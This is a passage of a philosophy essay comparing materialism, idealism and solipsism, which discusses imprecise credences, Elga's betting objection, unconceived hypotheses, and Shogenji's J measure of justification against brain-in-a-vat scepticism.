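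Carnap's argument works better for materialism and idealism. If they share the same laws, the same computer program generates both, and under both the mountain is there when nobody is looking and the patient's pain is real. They differ only about what things are in themselves. But for an idealist who thinks that every particle is a tiny subject, this is also a question about who feels something. Her view is close to "This rock is sad", one of Carnap's examples of nonsense. Someone who thinks that whether the paralysed patient is in pain is a real question needs a reason to deny that whether an electron has experiences is one too. The claim that it does is more obscure, because we know far less about what an electron's experience would be like, but that doesn't make it meaningless.

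What things are made of might also determine who is conscious. If so, two worlds whose inhabitants behaved in exactly the same way could differ greatly in which of them were conscious. *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (Summers and Arvan 2021) argues that if panpsychism is true, we may be able to live in a simulation only as brains in vats.

### Whether "physical" and "mental" are clear enough

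The difference between materialism and idealism also depends on what "physical" means. Chalmers points out that words such as "water" and "electron" refer to whatever has certain effects, and leave its inner nature open. If "physical" works the same way, an idealist who thinks electrons consist of experience also thinks they are physical. She could then accept that everything is both physical and mental. The two probabilities could add up to more than 1, so a person could consistently give materialism 0.9 and idealism 0.3.

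The materialist can restore the conflict only by adding that physical things are not fundamentally experiences. Her view then depends on the meaning of "mental", which seems clearer. Chalmers thinks that "experience" is less flexible than "electron", because each of us grasps directly what "experience" refers to. An idealist who says that there is something it is like to be an electron, in the sense in which there is something it is like to have toothache, makes a definite claim that the materialist denies.

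However, many idealists don't claim anything so definite. The cosmic mind that Chalmers found oddly austere has states that merely follow the equations of physics, so it seems to add little to those equations except the word "mind". The materialist's "matter" is no clearer if all she can say about it is that it obeys the same equations. If neither says more than this, Carnap seems to be right that they have only chosen different words.

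In that case we should count the two views as one, with a probability of 0.9 in the running example. Someone who relies on the principle of indifference would have two options instead of three, and her probability for solipsism would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though nobody had found anything in its favour.

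## Ranges of probability and suspended judgment

A person who sees no reason to trust either 1/3 or 1/2 as a probability for solipsism can decline to choose a number and say only that her credence lies in a range, or that she has no view.

### Credences without a single number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that more toothpaste will come next? You have no statistics about such people, and the case has no obvious symmetry. It seems natural to say that no exact figure is right and that your confidence should cover a range, say from 10% to 80%. (Elga goes on to argue that this natural answer is wrong.)

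Philosophers call a range of probabilities an *imprecise credence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything and updates it by Bayes's theorem, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. The committee contains more information than the ranges do, because it also shows how the probabilities are related. A member who gives idealism 0.6 gives its denial 0.4, and one who gives idealism 0.05 gives its denial 0.95, so the person can be certain that the two probabilities add up to 1 without having an exact number for either.

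The main reason for using ranges is that evidence can be too thin to support a single number. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, so a person should be 50% confident of drawing black. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third holds marbles of unknown colours. For the third urn, the principle of indifference gives black a probability of 1/2 if the options are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. The philosopher James M. Joyce thinks that any exact figure for the second or third urn goes beyond the evidence. The third urn is the closest match for idealism, because nobody has a full list of the alternatives.

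Suspending judgment is different from having a credence of exactly 50%. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if the next object is toothpaste and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she is exactly 50% confident of toothpaste, she is indifferent, and adding a dollar to the coin offer will make her prefer it. If her confidence ranges from 10% to 80%, she can't rank the two offers, with or without the extra dollar.

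Many people may be undecided about priors in this way. In *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, Schwarz suggests that rational priors are the ones that would lead to true beliefs in any situation that could easily have turned out to be actual. But he needs priors to judge which situations those are, so he ends up measuring other people's priors against his own. He still thinks that many priors are equally rational, and wonders whether this is because he has no determinate priors himself.

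### A range that never narrows

Suppose a person's credence in idealism runs from 0.05 to 0.6. The lowest member of her committee gives idealism odds of 1 to 19, and the highest gives it 3 to 2. If idealism and its rivals give every experience the same likelihood, each member multiplies its own odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged, as the top row of the table shows. The other rows show the odds if her experience were more probable on idealism than on its rivals.

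| How many times more probable her experience is on idealism | Lowest credence | Highest credence | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally probable) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

Moderate evidence would widen her range slightly, and strong evidence would narrow it almost to a single probability. If every experience is as likely under one hypothesis as under the others, her range does not change.

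A range from 0 to 1 also has the problem of *belief inertia*. It doesn't narrow even when the evidence is strong, because some of the probabilities in it start so close to 0 that they stay near it. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. (He isn't the Bradley who wrote about nested simulations.) He may be right, but this helps only people who have relevant evidence.

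Vallinder's argument also makes the figures 0.05 and 0.6 harder to defend. If only evidence can exclude someone from the committee, it must include members who give idealism 0.001 and 0.999, since no experience rules them out. So this person must have excluded them for some other reason, such as simplicity or her own opinion. Vallinder concludes that avoiding inertia requires a largely subjective starting range, which removes much of the range's advantage over a single subjective number.

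A range can also spread to other subjects. In a version of an example by Roger White, somebody who knows whether idealism is true paints over both faces of a fair coin. He writes "idealism is true" on one face and "idealism is false" on the other, putting the true sentence on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and "idealism is true" lands face up, so the coin has landed heads if and only if idealism is true. The person with the range had a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads before the toss, and now it runs from 0.05 to 0.6. White considers this a defect because the sentence doesn't seem to be evidence about the coin. But it is evidence for anyone with an opinion about idealism, and each committee member draws the correct conclusion from it.

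### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that people with imprecise credences can't bet sensibly. He offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with an exact credence will always want at least one of them, because A is favourable if her credence in rain is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. But if her credence ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse each bet. She may therefore turn down both and give up a certain $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do.

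She could avoid this by betting as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range. Elga replies that the range would then be pointless. The most she would pay for a ticket worth $100 if it rains would be exactly $45, and thin evidence can't justify an exact price any better than an exact credence.

In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Susanna Rinard replies by treating the range as a kind of vagueness. An action is definitely permissible if every committee member would permit it and definitely impermissible if none would. If the members disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. Members below 60% want her to accept A, and members above 40% want her to accept B. So for each bet alone, it is indeterminate whether she may refuse it. But no member would let her refuse both, so refusing both is definitely impermissible.

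This reply handles Elga's example, but it doesn't settle whether she should take bet A if it is the only bet offered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard's theory may also have trouble with people who prefer bets with known chances, such as a bet on a fair coin over one on a coin of unknown bias. The encyclopedia adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that a person can rank any two goods, which seems too strong. Elga has since acknowledged that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets.

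### Bets that nobody can settle

Elga's example works because we can look out of the window tomorrow and see whether it is raining. If idealism and its rivals predict the same experiences, nobody can ever settle a bet on idealism.

This is awkward for Ramsey and de Finetti, who explained credences by the bets a person is willing to make. A ticket that pays $100 if idealism is true is worthless because its owner can never collect, and so is a ticket that pays $100 if idealism is false. If the price a person would pay for each ticket measured her confidence, she would have no confidence that idealism is true and none that it is false, although it must be one or the other.

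In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi looks for a better betting prize than money, because dollars would be worth very little to someone who won a bet on hyperinflation. He considers chocolate, and then a new happy planet that appears far away and has no effect on us. On this account, an event has a probability of 10% if you don't care whether the planet appears when the event happens or when a random number generator gives a number below 0.10.

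The happy planet works well as a prize for bets on rain or hyperinflation. But if the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, Matolcsi can't tell whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. The prize fails completely for solipsism, because solipsism is false in any world that contains a happy planet. Chocolate is a slightly better prize, since a solipsist can enjoy the taste.

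Matolcsi therefore refuses to give probabilities for such questions and asks which decision depends on the answer. How much to sacrifice for strangers, for example, depends on whether solipsism is true. It is harder to think of a decision that depends on whether materialism or an idealism with the same laws and people is true, unless the idealist also thinks that electrons can suffer.

Credences can also be defined by comparisons instead of betting prices. If a person is more confident of idealism than of drawing a black marble from an urn with 30 black marbles in a hundred, but less confident of it than of drawing one from an urn with 40, her credence in idealism is between 0.3 and 0.4. If she can't make the comparison for any urn with between 5 and 60 black marbles, her credence runs from 0.05 to 0.6. These comparisons explain what her numbers mean, but not which numbers she ought to have.

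### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The true theory may also be one that no philosopher has proposed. A list of metaphysical theories from 1950 would almost certainly have left out Müller's algorithmic idealism, and today's list probably leaves out some theories too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on atheism makes a similar point about gods. Most atheists have considered only one or two concepts of God, and there may be legitimate concepts that nobody has formed yet. An atheist who has good reasons to reject every god she has heard of still hasn't shown that no god exists.

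A careful person has to reserve some probability for views other than materialism, idealism and solipsism. She can't count these other views or work out what they predict, so she has no basis for deciding how much to reserve. She might divide the rest between those three in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1.

| Reserved for views not on the list | Materialism | Idealism | Solipsism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
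| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the ratios are the same in every row. If she can justify making materialism twice as probable as idealism, she knows only that the probability of idealism is at most 1/3.

Her ratio of 2 to 1 compares only the versions of materialism and idealism she has considered. Some of the views that nobody has thought of will be new kinds of materialism or idealism, so the ratio for materialism and idealism in general might be quite different.

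### Comparing evidence without priors

Elliott Sober, who tried to improve Reichenbach's argument about the cube, thinks that even when we can't justify any priors, we can still ask which of two stated hypotheses makes an observation more probable, and by how much. In one of his examples, you hear noises from your attic and wonder whether gremlins are bowling up there. The gremlin hypothesis makes the noises very probable, so the noises favour it over the hypothesis that the attic is empty and silent, but it doesn't follow that there are probably gremlins.

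A person with no priors can therefore still say that Schwitzgebel's chess games favour an external world by about 150 to 1 over a version of solipsism that gives him an even chance of winning each game, but not over a version tailored to fit the results.

Sober's modest approach seems right where it applies, but it applies only to hypotheses specific enough to have likelihoods. Bare materialism is compatible with both a universe of cold gas and a universe full of people. To find its likelihood, we would have to average the likelihoods of all its versions, weighted by how probable each version is, so we would need prior probabilities again.

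### Le Poidevin's agnosticism and Draper's reply

Robin Le Poidevin uses a similar difficulty to argue for agnosticism about God. Draper sets out the argument in the encyclopedia entry on atheism:

1. There is no firm basis for judging theism or atheism intrinsically more probable than the other.
2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours one over the other.
3. So there is no firm basis for judging either more probable than the other.
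4. So nobody knows that theism is true or that atheism is true.

Le Poidevin supports the first premise by arguing that vaguer claims are more probable, and that nobody can show whether theism is vaguer or more specific than its denial. One defence of the second premise is that atheism covers many hypotheses, which fit the evidence to very different degrees. Someone would have to average over all of them, and no one has tried.

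The argument applies to idealism with little change. The denial of idealism includes materialism, dualism and any other alternatives, including those nobody has thought of, so it is at least as hard to assess as atheism.

Draper replies that the third step doesn't follow from the first two, because we may be able to compare theism with one specific rival even if we can't compare it with atheism as a whole. The rival he uses is reductive physicalism, roughly the view that minds are entirely physical. Suppose theism is at most ten times as probable as reductive physicalism before the evidence. If the evidence then favours reductive physicalism by a thousand to one, reductive physicalism ends up at least a hundred times as probable as theism. Theism therefore has a probability below 1%, however probable the other kinds of atheism are.

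The method works mainly for showing that a view is improbable. Someone who showed that theism was far more probable than reductive physicalism would still have to deal with every other kind of atheism.

The same method works against plain solipsism if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose solipsism is at most a hundred times as probable beforehand as a materialism with stable laws, and the order in experience favours that materialism by a million to one. Solipsism then has a probability below 1 in 10,000. But the evidence can't favour materialism over a tailored solipsism, so any limit on the probability of tailored solipsism has to come from comparing the priors. Draper compares priors when he argues that source physicalism and source idealism are equally probable, but Le Poidevin could reply that his comparison has no firm basis either.

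It is plausible to deny that something exists for lack of evidence only if it would probably have given us evidence of itself. Nobody should deny that there is intelligent life in distant galaxies just because no one has detected any. The same limit applies if a solipsist uses the razor of denial to go beyond agnosticism about the external world. An external world would produce the same experiences that the tailored solipsist already predicts, so the lack of evidence against her view gives her no reason to deny that the world exists.

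### Shogenji's measure of justification

Suppose someone can justify odds of eight to one in favour of the real world over a brain in a vat. Shogenji argues in his 2018 book that she is still not entitled to accept that the world is real, because the non-committal claim "the world is real or I am a brain in a vat" is always at least as probable.

Since a threshold on probability lets in unwelcome beliefs, he replaces it with a threshold on a measure called J, which he derived in an earlier paper. Shogenji (2009), in *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy*, starts from the idea that we want to gain true beliefs as well as to avoid false ones. A person who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, he defines

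J(h, e) = [log₂ P(h | e) − log₂ P(h)] / [−log₂ P(h)]

The denominator is the amount of information in h, measured in bits. A claim with a prior probability of 1/8 contains 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. The numerator is how much of that information the evidence provides. If the evidence raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2, it provides 2 of the 3 bits, so J is 2/3. J is 1 when the evidence makes the claim certain, and 0 when the evidence doesn't change the claim's probability, however high that probability was to begin with.

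This prevents the earlier trick with the die. "Either solipsism is true or this die will not land on one" had a probability of 0.85, but no evidence had raised it that high, so its J is 0 and nobody may accept it.

However, J has the strange consequence that a person may accept two claims together even when they are probably not both true. Suppose two unrelated claims each go from a probability of 1/8 to 1/2, so that J is 2/3 for each. The probability that both are true goes from 1/64 to only 1/4, but this is 4 of the 6 bits needed for certainty, so J is again 2/3 and a threshold of 2/3 still allows a person to accept both. Shogenji answers that J measures justification and not confidence, and that a person should still use her confidence to work out expected values. By his own account, then, what J implies about accepting the real world doesn't change the probability that the real world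 exists.

### Supersedure

Suppose somebody looks at a mat and seems to see a cat. The second column of the table shows the probabilities she gave the three claims before she looked. The experience makes each claim ten times as probable.

| Claim | Before | After | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real cat is on the mat | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| I am in a vat, and a computer is showing me a cat on the mat | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
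| One or the other | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.96 |

If the threshold is 0.85, she may accept that there is a real cat. She may also accept the third claim, which has a higher J. But once she has accepted the third claim, the probability of a real cat is 8/9 with or without the experience (0.8 out of 0.9 with it, 0.08 out of 0.09 without it). Looking at the mat then doesn't help her choose between the cat and the vat, so J falls to 0.

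Shogenji calls this *supersedure*. One hypothesis supersedes another if both pass the threshold, the first has the higher J, and the second no longer passes once we take the first for granted. In his view, the person should remain non-committal between the cat and the vat. Her odds of eight to one don't help, because she already had them before she looked, and J doesn't count that in a hypothesis's favor.

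People who think a good prior can justify a belief will see this as a fault in J. They can also point out that supersedure rules out far too much. Bread has always nourished us, but "bread nourishes" and "bread has nourished until now and will be poisonous from now on" fit that evidence equally well. The statement that one or the other is true supersedes both, so under J no one may accept that the next slice will be nourishing. Shogenji admits this and concludes that J alone can't justify belief in the real world or in induction.

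### Choosing a model first

He solves this by choosing a statistical model before applying J. He imagines a machine that shows green or blue each time someone presses a button. In ten presses it shows green nine times and blue once. In the simplest model, green has the same chance every time, estimated from the data as 0.9. A sceptic suggests instead that the chance was 0.9 for the first ten presses and is zero from now on.

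Statisticians often use a score called AIC, one of the methods Shogenji discusses, to choose between models. It measures how badly a model fits the data and adds 2 for each number in the model that must be estimated from the data. Lower scores are better. The scores below are an illustration using his data.

| Model | Numbers left for the data to set | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance on every press | 1 | 8.5 |
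| One chance for the first ten presses, another afterwards | 2 | 10.5 |
| One chance for the first ten presses, zero afterwards | 1 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 for the first ten presses, zero afterwards | 0 | 6.5 |

Shogenji expects the sceptic to use the second model, which scores worse than the first. It also can't produce her hypothesis, because ten presses give no information about the eleventh. He treats the brain in a vat the same way. The sceptic has to describe the natural world and also explain how someone creates the illusion of it, which makes her model more complex without making it fit any better.

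Schupbach objects that the sceptic can use the third model instead. It leaves only one number to estimate from the data, so it is as simple as Shogenji's by this measure, and it produces the sceptic's hypothesis. A sceptic about the external world can similarly describe the deception in full detail beforehand, leaving nothing to adjust. The hypothesis then competes on equal terms again, and supersedure returns.

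Shogenji anticipated this and forbids models that contain numbers the researcher chose using the present data. Otherwise anyone could fix every number after seeing the results and escape the penalty, as in the last row of the table. Schupbach replies that this rule rejects a model because of how somebody thought of it, whereas Shogenji writes that once a model is on the list, "only the data can justify its rejection". Another sceptic might have thought of the same model before anyone pressed the button.

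Schupbach's objection succeeds against a measure that counts only adjustable numbers, because that measure does not penalize a hypothesis for a detail fixed in advance. But such a detail does lower the hypothesis's prior probability, as tailoring does for any hypothesis. The machine could have changed after any press, so the hypothesis that it changed after exactly the tenth can get only a small share of the prior probability. Bradley's result about simulations gives the real world a further small advantage. Anyone who relies on these arguments about priors, however, has to explain why a favourable prior is a good enough reason to accept that the world is real.
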